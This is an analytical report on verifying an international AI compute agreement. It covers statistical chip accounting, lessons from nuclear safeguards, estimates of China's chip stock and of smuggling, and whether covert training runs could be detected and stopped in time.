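A random error varies from one measurement to the next, while a systematic error stays the same. Suppose the example state's chips are spread over 100 data centres with 20,000 H100e each, and the delivery records for each site have a standard error of 2%, or 400 H100e. If the errors are random and independent, overestimates at some sites offset underestimates at others. The standard error for the whole country is then 400 × √100 = 4,000 H100e, or 0.2%, and the smallest detectable diversion is about 11,700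 H100e. If the errors have one common cause, such as a supplier that counts cancelled orders as deliveries, they don't offset each other. The standard error is then 40,000, and the smallest detectable diversion is again about 117,000.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't reduce a systematic error. Nuclear inspectors estimate the error by measuring a reference sample whose content they know, and then correct their other measurements. Chip inspectors could count every chip at a few randomly chosen sites, compare the counts with the delivery records for those sites, and correct the national figure. Some error would remain, and the correction would be wrong if the state had kept unusually tidy records at the sites it expected inspectors to visit.

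### Sudden and gradual diversion

Accounting errors can hide the loss of chips better when a state takes them a few at a time than when it takes them all at once. Suppose inspectors count the declared stock exactly every month, and the only errors are in that month's records of deliveries and scrapping, with a standard error of 5,000 H100e. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% a year over twelve monthly tests, the verifier must set its alarm level at about 13,150 H100e. If the state takes 20,000 H100e in one month, the verifier has a 91% chance of detecting the loss that month. If the state takes the same amount in twelve equal monthly parts, the chance that any of the twelve tests raises an alarm is only 12%.

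Adding up the monthly gaps over the year improves the chance of detection. The losses add up to the full 20,000 chips, while random errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the yearly total is 5,000 × √12, or about 17,300. One test of that total has a 31% chance of detecting the diversion. If the monthly errors were systematic, the standard error would grow to 60,000 and the chance would drop to 9%.

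Taking chips slowly delays the state's covert training run. Even if the state added each chip to the run on arrival, training with 10^26 FLOP would take about 325 days, compared with 145 days if it had all 20,000 chips from the start. That gives the verifier longer to find the project by other means. But a verifier that waits for the yearly total would learn whether chips were missing only after the run had finished.

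Statisticians have developed sequential tests for this problem, which update a running score whenever a new figure arrives. A common one is Page's test. Each month the verifier adds the latest gap to its score, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the score to zero if it has become negative:

new score = max(0, old score + latest gap − allowance).

The test raises an alarm when the score passes a set level. If a state is honest, the allowance keeps pulling the score back towards zero, but a steady loss larger than the allowance pushes it up.

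With an allowance of 2,500 H100e and an alarm level of 20,000, the example state would cause a false alarm about once in 28 years. If it took 5,000 H100e a month, the score would rise by an average of 2,500 a month and trigger the alarm after about eight months, by which time it would have taken about 42,000. If it took 1,667 a month, which is less than the allowance, random errors would take more than four years on average to push the score over the alarm level. The same settings are also poor at catching sudden losses. If the score were zero and 20,000 H100e disappeared in one month, the chance of an alarm that month would be 31%, compared with 91% for the simple monthly test.

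No single setting is best for every pattern of theft, so Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared several sequential tests by the expected time to detect a loss and the probability of detecting an abrupt one. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) compares a single yearly test of the running total with more frequent tests, allowing for both random and systematic errors. It concludes that when operators close their balances often, it makes sense to decide after each new figure whether to raise an alarm or keep watching. A chip verifier could run a monthly test alongside a sequential one if it set both alarm levels slightly higher to limit the combined false-alarm probability.

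Sequential tests have trouble distinguishing systematic errors from diversion, because a supplier that overstates its deliveries by 1,667 chips a month produces the same figures as a state that diverts 1,667 a month. The verifier could measure the usual monthly discrepancy during a trial period and subtract it from later ones. But if the state were already diverting chips during the trial, the verifier would subtract the diversion as well.

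The Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain shows how slowly people can react to a steady loss, even with good data. In 2001 its operator, BNFL, and officials from the European nuclear inspectorate Euratom described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. A pipe later began to leak, and solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium collected inside the plant. According to Lyman, nobody noticed for eight months, and confirming the leak took another month. The accounting staff were the first to notice, since several of the safety instruments weren't working. BNFL then said in its own review that the accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time. A compute verifier that collected monthly figures would also need someone whose job was to act on them.

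### The record of plutonium plants

The best-known criticism of nuclear accounting comes from Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a private group, he asked whether inspectors could detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, from a large reprocessing plant. According to Lyman, Miller used the formula above but with a detection probability of 95%, which makes the multiplier 3.29. For the plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan, with a measurement error of 1% and one stocktaking a year, the smallest diversion inspectors could detect was 246 kg, about thirty times the amount they were looking for.

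The same percentage error hides more plutonium in a larger plant and more chips in a larger stock. Miller's figure implies that roughly 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant each year, so 8 kg is about 0.1% of the total, and a 1% error is about ten times as large. Similarly, 20,000 H100e are 1% of the example state's stock, and a 2% error is twice as large.

Two plants at Tokai in Japan had large gaps in their material accounts. One made reactor fuel from plutonium powder, which stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks. By 1994, six years after the plant started up, its material unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kg. The operator, PNC, could measure the residue inside the equipment, but only with an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was residue, inspectors could not use this measurement to rule out that someone had taken 8 kg. The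 IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the sealed boxes that held the equipment and recover the powder, but PNC refused.

The Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public in 1994. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, reported that Japanese officials admitted they had known about the problem since 1988. They insisted that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the residue. PNC then agreed to clean out the plant. By November 1996, after spending $100 million, it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg, which suggests that most of the plutonium had been in the equipment all along. Lyman gives the episode as an example of how slowly such discrepancies are resolved. If the plutonium had really been diverted, the state would have had years to use it.

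The other Tokai plant reprocessed spent fuel. In January 2003 Japan said that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium on arrival than reactor operators had estimated they were sending, a difference of nearly 3%. Accountants call this a shipper-receiver difference and record it separately from material unaccounted for. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg of it to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman wondered how anyone could have such precise figures for waste that is so hard to measure. Estimating a country's chips from sales would have similar weaknesses, because it would mean comparing a calculated number with a counted one, and the state would probably attribute much of the difference to scrap that nobody could examine any more.

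Small gaps can also add up. *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group critical of nuclear power, notes that the material unaccounted for could be less than a bomb's worth each year but more than that over several years. It also gives the Japanese government's reply that inspectors use seals and surveillance as well as accounts. The reply has some force, because a camera that shows nothing leaving a building is evidence that a gap in the books is an error. The reply would be stronger for chips, because inspectors wouldn't have to recount the chips in a sealed server rack.

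Lyman blames these gaps on residue, scrap, poor estimates and careless operators. The gaps don't show that states stole plutonium, but they do show that enough plutonium for several bombs can be missing from the accounts for years, because the operator has a plausible innocent explanation and checking it is expensive. Checking should be cheaper with chips, since a state that says it has a chip can show it to inspectors. But if the state says it threw the chip away five years ago, inspectors face much the same problem as with plutonium waste.

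### A baseline accurate to 0.1%

An error of 0.1% on the example state's stock would be 2,000 H100e, the contents of 250 eight-chip servers. That percentage is half what the IAEA expects at enrichment plants, which have the lowest expected error of the bulk plants it inspects. It is a plausible target for chips because they can be counted, but the verifier would need good records from the start.

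*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes to establish where chips are on a starting date, either through self-reports that inspectors check in person or by monitoring factories. Cameras or devices on the chips would then track them. Self-reports and counting can produce a very accurate total for the chips a state declares. But if the state leaves out 100,000 chips, they are absent from both the opening and closing stock, so every later balance comes out at zero. The verifier therefore needs an independent record of what the state has acquired.

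Suppose manufacturers' records show that 2,200,000 H100e have reached the state, and inspectors find 2,000,000. The state says that its companies resold, scrapped or lost the other 200,000. To reduce the error to 2,000, the verifier would have to establish what happened to 99% of the missing chips. An honest state whose companies crushed old servers without recording the serial numbers could not prove this. The parties could agree to write off the undocumented chips, but a dishonest state could then keep as many chips as they wrote off.

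A directory of chips and their owners, like the one Shavit proposes, would make later changes easier to track. Factories would have to hand over their rejects, and owners would have to surrender dead chips before removing them from the list. The verifier could also match each export with an import. The IAEA does this for nuclear material, comparing shipments with receipts and sending states the results twice a year. Baker recommends building a limited verification system early and closing its gaps when governments are willing. Chip accounts are a good candidate for an early start, because each month without a register adds chips whose history will have to be reconstructed later.

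Waiting for the stock to grow doesn't fix a late start. If the example state's stock grew to 8,000,000 H100e and the verifier had perfect records for all the new chips, an initial error of 40,000 H100e would fall from 2% to 0.5% of the total. But the error itself would not shrink, so the smallest detectable diversion would remain 117,000 H100e until the old chips wore out.

With an error of 0.1%, the state in the baseline case could still hold back about 5,900 H100e and have at least a 10% chance of escaping notice. Those chips would take about 16 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only five days for one of 10^24. If the state held back 1,000 H100e, the chance of detection would be 13%, and if it held back 100, the chance would be nearly equal to the false-alarm probability. The verifier would also have to know its own accuracy. If it set its alarm level for an error of 0.1% but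 the real error was 0.5%, it would flag an honest state 37% of the time.

Smuggled chips are even harder to detect, because the inspected state's accounts may have no record of them. If a manufacturer sold them to a buyer in another country, the shortfall would appear in that country's balance. The verifier would then need accurate accounts for every country with a sizeable stock. If the world has 30 million H100e, an error of 0.1% on the total would hide up to about 88,000 H100e. Chips from a secret factory would not appear in any country's accounts.

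## What is known about real chip stocks

A verifier starting work today would have no register of serial numbers, so it would have to base its first estimate of each country's chips on company accounts, customs records, court files and news reports. Outside analysts already use these sources, and the spread of their estimates indicates how large the verifier's initial error would be.

### The world's stock

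Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then, if chips begin operating three months after they are sold.

These totals are estimates. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's output from the company's revenue and the mix of models it was selling, then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it handled Oracle's chips, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The error was about fifty times the size of the 20,000-chip violation in the example state.

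Searching for buildings finds far fewer chips. *Largest AI Data Center* reports that Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers 5.2 million H100e, about 26% of world capacity, because the researchers looked for the largest sites first. Company inventories would cover more, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. A verifier could therefore account for most of it by dealing with these five American companies. The remaining 29%, nearly 6 million H100e, includes almost all of the disputed compute.

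### China's stock

China's chip stock is hard to count because the country makes some of its own chips and has obtained others despite American export controls. The United States bans exports of Nvidia's best chips to China. It eased its controls on the weaker H200 this year, but set conditions that make shipments difficult, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

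ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the chips by source.

| Source | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
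| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows total about 1.8 million H100e in China, close to the 2 million that the example state declares. Rented chips are in other countries, often in Southeast Asia, and would appear in those countries' accounts. If a host country stayed out of the agreement, a Chinese developer could train there without creating a gap in China's balance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e for the rented amount, with the lower end more likely.

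Estimates of legal imports have the narrowest range because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Domestic production is less certain. ChinaTalk attributes about 1.25 million chips to Huawei, or 700,000 H100e, but doubts remain about whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speed.

China's output is small next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the figure at about 4% even under assumptions it considers very aggressive, including two million Huawei chips that year. Epoch AI says the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with an AI chip. Records of memory production and purchases could therefore help a verifier set an upper limit on the number of chips Huawei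 could have made, regardless of how many rejects its factories reported. Smuggled memory would raise that limit.

ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on demand, under the same title the day after its first. In it, Nick Corvino estimates that Chinese AI services need 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumes that the chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which implies 431,000 H100e, and adds 128,000 for training. He then divides the total of about 558,000 by 20%, his guess at the share of China's chips that are working at any moment, and gets a total stock of 2.8 million H100e.

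That matches the first estimate, and the two authors did not compare numbers beforehand. But the match is weak evidence because the 20% is so uncertain. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. He also acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

### The official Chinese figure

The Chinese government's published total for "intelligent computing" was 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), which cites the National Data Administration. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, the speed assumed here for an H100, so the total corresponds to about 1.6 million H100e. This is about 12% below ChinaTalk's estimate for chips on Chinese soil, well within that estimate's margin of error.

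The conversion above assumes that the operations use 16-bit numbers. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, an unsigned web notice about a later figure, specifies that precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if officials were counting 8-bit operations, the same total would represent about 800,000 H100e.

The official series also shows an odd jump in the second half of 2025. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that the total for June 2026 was up 177% in a year, which implies about 790,000 PFLOPS in June 2025. The total would then have had to double in six months to reach the year-end figure. That increase would be about 800,000 H100e, almost as much as ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese companies' total production to date. Officials may have widened what they count, or the two agencies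 behind the figures may count differently. An industry forecast in Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* implies a total of about 1.37 million PFLOPS for 2025, about 220,000 H100e below the official one.

Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) also reports that China's computing facilities had a utilisation rate of 71.4%. Corvino would have estimated 780,000 H100e if he had divided by that rate instead of 20%. The official rate may measure something different from Corvino's 20%, such as how much capacity customers have booked. A verifier would need the definitions of both official numbers, and a breakdown by chip model and owner, to use them in an inventory balance.

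### How many chips smugglers have moved

Among estimates of the chips inside China, the estimate for smuggled chips has the widest range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute.

Public allegations of smuggling to China cover almost 300,000 H100e. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so the figure is not a firm minimum. Epoch still considers it almost certain that the real total is higher, because some smuggling escapes notice.

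Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged amount. In the first, American prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. Epoch converts the $2.5 billion to 141,000 H100e. The second case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and resembles the inventory balance in the previous section. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips would equal about 111,000 H100e. In Epoch's model, anywhere from none to all of them could have reached China.

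To get from cases to a total, Epoch uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. In simplified form, the calculation is

smuggled total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that becomes public.

A rough hand calculation starts with three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others, which add up to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch also assumes that about 80% of reporting is accurate, which reduces the total to 150,000, and that 25% of smuggling becomes public, which raises it to about 610,000. If the public share were 80%, the total would be about 190,000, and if it were 10%, about 1.5 million. Epoch's own simulation of these cases gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the assumed public share explains nearly all of the spread.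 Epoch based the 25% on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

Epoch checks this against a second simulation, based on the resale market in China. It multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells (roughly 200 to 12,000 a year), and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch's headline estimate averages the two simulations, with more weight on the first.

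Averaging the two simulations narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch says it is unclear how many chips it has observed twice, so the published range may be too narrow.

### Other evidence on smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It models smuggling through shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers and through real cloud companies that order large quantities and re-export some of the chips.

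Epoch's resale model borrows from CNAS, and ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure into 2025, so the similarity of the published estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than agreement between independent estimates would be. A single case can also shift an estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to news of the Supermicro indictment. A verifier that estimated undeclared chips this way would have to revise its baseline whenever someone was caught.

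Trade records that name the chips give much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. Together these amounts are 0.6% of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and believes the true volume is almost certainly higher. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that buyers often hide the chips inside large orders for many products. Some of the shipping records also lack weights or list suspiciously round values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted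 Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

National totals can reveal more than individual shipments. Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. The comparison can't show what the servers contained, and Epoch claims only that the gap is consistent with smuggling.

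The highest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. The firm has not disclosed the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* calculates that this could mean 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million of the newer B200s, equivalent to about 2.1 million and 3.8 million H100e respectively. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment, which roughly doubles the power needed per chip, all these figures would be about half as large.

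### From the published range to a detectable diversion

The formula for the smallest detectable diversion needs a standard error. If Epoch's estimate followed a bell curve, its 90% range would be 3.29 standard errors wide, so

σ = (1,600,000 − 290,000) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 400,000 H100e.

Multiplying by 2.93, as in the previous section, gives about 1.17 million H100e. A verifier relying on this estimate could miss a diversion of more than a million chips, over half of the example state's declared stock. Its chance of detecting 20,000 hidden chips would be under 6%, compared with a false-alarm probability of 5%.

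The calculation is crude for two reasons. First, the range is lopsided, with the median 370,000 above the bottom and 940,000 below the top, so it makes more sense to treat the estimate as typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. The verifier would then have a 90% chance of noticing only when the real number of smuggled chips was about 4.6 times the number a state admitted to. A state that admitted to 300,000 could have almost 1.4 million before detection became that likely. Second, Epoch's range reflects its researchers' uncertainty, whereas the formula is meant for an instrument whose errors have been measured. Nobody has compared such estimates with a true count, so the actual false-alarm probability may not be 5%.

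Even so, the exercise shows which errors matter most. The middle column below combines Epoch's range for smuggling with ChinaTalk's ranges for legal imports and domestic production. The right column uses invented figures for a verifier with much better access.

| Source of error | Standard error from public data, H100e | With records and site visits, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 53,000 | 5,000 |
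| Domestic production | 164,000 | 20,000 |
| Smuggling | 398,000 | 50,000 |
| All together, if independent | 434,000 | 54,000 |
| Smallest detectable diversion | 1.27 million | 158,000 |

Perfect records of legal imports and domestic production would only lower the detectable diversion from 1.27 million to 1.17 million.

### What better access would change

With Nvidia's sales records, a verifier could count chips instead of estimating their number from revenue. The records would help less with smuggling, much of which happens after a sale that looks legitimate. In the Supermicro case, the manufacturer's books would show a customer in Southeast Asia. The verifier would need to follow chips through resellers and compare customs records from the exporting and importing countries, ideally by serial number, since traders can misstate the value and description of goods.

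Site visits would show whether the chips had stayed at their recorded locations. Comparing imports with the equipment on site revealed the Megaspeed gap. A verifier could do the same for every large buyer in the transit countries, but would also have to visit Chinese data centres to learn how many of the missing chips were there.

China's government could provide much of the information about the country's chip stocks. Its national computing platform monitors 1,129 facilities, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reports that China also has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. Those centres alone must hold over half a million chips, and would be an obvious place to start counting.

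An honest declaration would have to include smuggled chips, which could expose the people who supplied them to prosecution. China might leave them out for that reason alone, and the verifier could not tell this omission from preparation for a covert project. The parties could solve the problem with an amnesty for chips that owners declared by a fixed date.

With the access assumed in the table, the verifier would still have about a 10% chance of noticing 20,000 hidden chips. It could reliably detect a hidden stock of 158,000 H100e, but a stock that size would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 days. To establish an accurate baseline, the verifier would have to trace most of the smuggled chips individually.

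### Smuggling as a guide to treaty violations

Smugglers have evaded controls with fairly simple methods. In a Florida case that Fortune (2026) describes, prosecutors alleged that the defendants used a fake property company to ship 400 Nvidia chips to China. Defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly showed auditors substitute servers and moved identification labels onto them. Treaty inspectors would therefore have to read a chip's identity from the chip itself. Taiwanese authorities discovered another scheme involving 130 servers during a drug investigation, but 74 had already reached China.

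Enforcement has also been slow. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro case went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about 29,000 H100e at Epoch's conversion rate. Prosecutors announced charges ten months later, in March 2026. American officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges, so they knew something before the public did. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that American officials arrested a businessman in October 2026 over servers allegedly shipped in 2023 and 2024.

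A treaty verifier should do better than export-control enforcers in some respects. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government has no duty to stop the trade once the chips arrive. Under a treaty, it would have to declare them and admit inspectors. The American agency that enforces the controls also has little money. CNAS calculates that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double the agency's annual enforcement budget.

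In other respects, a covert government project would be harder to find than smuggling. Dealers in smuggled chips have to advertise, which is how journalists found dozens of them. A government supplying its own secret data centre doesn't need to advertise, and it can take chips from a domestic factory without moving them across a border. Epoch's assumption that 25% of smuggling becomes public therefore can't be used as a treaty's detection probability, especially since it doesn't specify how soon the smuggling is discovered.

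Commercial smuggling would make a covert project harder to detect, because any missing shipment could have gone to an ordinary company that wanted better chips. If an agreement let such companies buy those chips legally for use in monitored data centres, they would have less reason to smuggle, and the verifier could be more suspicious of shipments that still went missing.

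## Training time against the speed of detection and response

Accounting errors and smuggling could leave a state with tens of thousands of chips that the verifier knows nothing about. Other states could still stop a forbidden training run on those chips if the verifier discovered it early enough.

### The timing condition

Timely detection requires that

detection time + confirmation time + response time < breakout time.

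Detection time is the period from the start of the violation to the first solid sign of it. Confirmation then includes questioning the inspected state and visiting the site. The response, which could range from negotiation to military force, has to stop the training run before it is complete.

Confirmation could be fairly quick under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the treaty banning chemical weapons. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, an Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the state would have to let inspectors into the suspected site within 24 hours. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft sets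 no deadline for the council's decision. States with credible evidence could act without the council, for instance with cyberattacks or airstrikes, but outside emergencies they would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions, which could easily take longer than the training run.

Suppose detection takes 90 days, confirmation 14 and the response 60, for a total of 164 days. A state with 20,000 hidden chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 145 days, 19 days before other states could stop it. The run needs about 2.9 million chip-days, and dividing by 164 days gives about 17,600 chips, the most the state could use if others are to stop the run in time. If the state had 100,000 hidden chips, detection, confirmation and response would together have to take less than 29 days.

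### How the limit changes the deadline

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval for those above 10^22. The ban is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the middle of that year 50 to 100 models were above the proposed limit. They aim to set the limit low enough that models trained under it with 2025 algorithms would not be dangerous, with some margin for better algorithms.

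| Hidden chips, H100e | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 years | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 29 days |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 35 hours |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |

With 20,000 hidden chips, a state would reach 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours. Even if another state complained the moment the run began, the run would be over before the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging the complaint. If detection, confirmation and response took 164 days, other states could stop a run of this size only if it used no more than about 176 chips. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

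Whether the verifier can detect a training run in time therefore depends on the limit chosen. If the run uses 20,000 chips, the verifier has almost five months to detect it under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and a day and a half under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

A low limit can still be useful if the state wants a much larger model. A state that needs 10^26 FLOP would break a limit of 10^24 on the second day and then have to train for another 143 days. Other states would have grounds to intervene throughout that time. With a limit of 10^26, the same run on declared chips would be legal until it was almost finished.

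But if a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is already dangerous, the verifier has to find the chips before training starts. The draft treaty tries to make this possible by banning undeclared clusters of more than 16 H100e, so that a state violates the treaty as soon as it assembles a larger one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They assume the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at 50% of peak speed, which makes them about 2.5 times as fast as the chips in the example state. At that speed, 20,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days instead of 145.

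### A constant chance of detection

No verifier can count on discovering a project after exactly 90 days. With a constant chance of discovery, it also has to subtract the time needed for confirmation and response from the time available. Let p be the chance of discovering the project within a year, B the breakout time in days, and R the number of days that confirmation and response take together. The probability of discovering the project in time is then

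P = 1 − (1 − p)^((B − R) ÷ 365),

or zero if R is greater than B.

If p is 50%, the verifier has a 24% chance of discovering a 145-day run before it ends. If other states need 60 days to confirm the violation and respond, the verifier has to discover the run by day 85, and the chance drops to 15%. Cutting the 60 days to 30 would raise the chance to 20%, and increasing p to 75% instead would raise it to 28%. To have a 90% chance of discovering the run by day 85, the verifier would need a 56% chance of discovering it each month. The verifier would then discover a project after 37 days on average, compared with 527 days if p is 50%.

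A constant chance of detection is a poor assumption if inspectors follow a timetable. Suppose they visit every 90 days and always detect a run that is under way. A state could start training the day after a visit and pass day 85 before the next one, so the chance of timely detection would be zero. The same number of visits at random times would give the inspectors a 61% chance of arriving by day 85. Random timing also makes the formula more realistic, because the state can't choose a safe period.

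The chance of discovery also varies over the course of a project, because setting up a data centre is more conspicuous than training in a finished one. A state that completed its hidden data centre before the agreement took effect would already be past the most conspicuous stage. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that this could change as governments recognised the military and political importance of AI. But the chance of discovery could also rise over time as more people learned about a project or clues accumulated.

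Some projects are also better hidden than others. Suppose half of them have a flaw that the verifier will notice within a year, and the other half are undetectable. The verifier would discover 50% of projects in the first year and none after that. Assuming a constant 50% chance of detection each year would give the wrong estimate that 99.9% are discovered within ten years. A project that has survived for a long time may therefore be well hidden rather than close to discovery.

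### What shortens breakout

Better algorithms shorten breakout time, but estimates of how quickly algorithms are improving vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six a year, based on research from 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a factor of about 3.2, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then measured how much capability rose with computing power among models that a developer had trained in the same way, and attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to algorithms. They had enough data for only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series. Two implied gains of four- to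 fivefold a year, and the third, Llama 3.1, implied twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The next table shows how such rates would affect a covert project with 20,000 chips, assuming the state wants a model that would take 10^26 FLOP to train at the time the agreement is signed.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Training time after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
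|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 96 days | 64 days | 43 days |
| 3 times | 48 days | 16 days | 5 days |
| 6 times | 24 days | 4 days | 16 hours |

If confirmation and response take 60 days, a threefold annual improvement makes timely detection impossible after about ten months, even if the verifier discovers every run on its first day. With a sixfold annual improvement, this happens after six months, and with a 1.5-fold improvement, after a little over two years. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but the verifier would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

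In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question whether algorithms become more efficient at the same rate for projects of every size. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using experiments with small models and a review of other research, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scales. They attribute most of the difference to improvements that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

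This would make better algorithms less useful to a very small project. That is only somewhat reassuring for a verifier, because the models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters (weights), and a run of 10^24 FLOP is far larger than anything the experiments covered. More encouragingly, much of the measured progress may have come from growing computing budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas. If so, an agreement that stopped developers from scaling up might also slow the improvement in algorithms, and breakout would shrink more slowly than the table suggests.

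Training efficiency can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2. An equally large advance would cut a 145-day run to 20 days. If a state kept the advance secret, the verifier would not know that it had less time to detect the run and respond. The draft treaty therefore bans research into more efficient training, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could be hard to detect.

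More efficient chips make the project easier to hide, because the state needs fewer of them and less electricity for the same computing power. Training is no faster on 20,000 H100e of newer chips than on 20,000 H100s, because H100e already measures computing power. The state also gets more computing power per dollar, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Including better algorithms, it projects that a run that needs 10,000 H100s will need only about 1,000 two years later.

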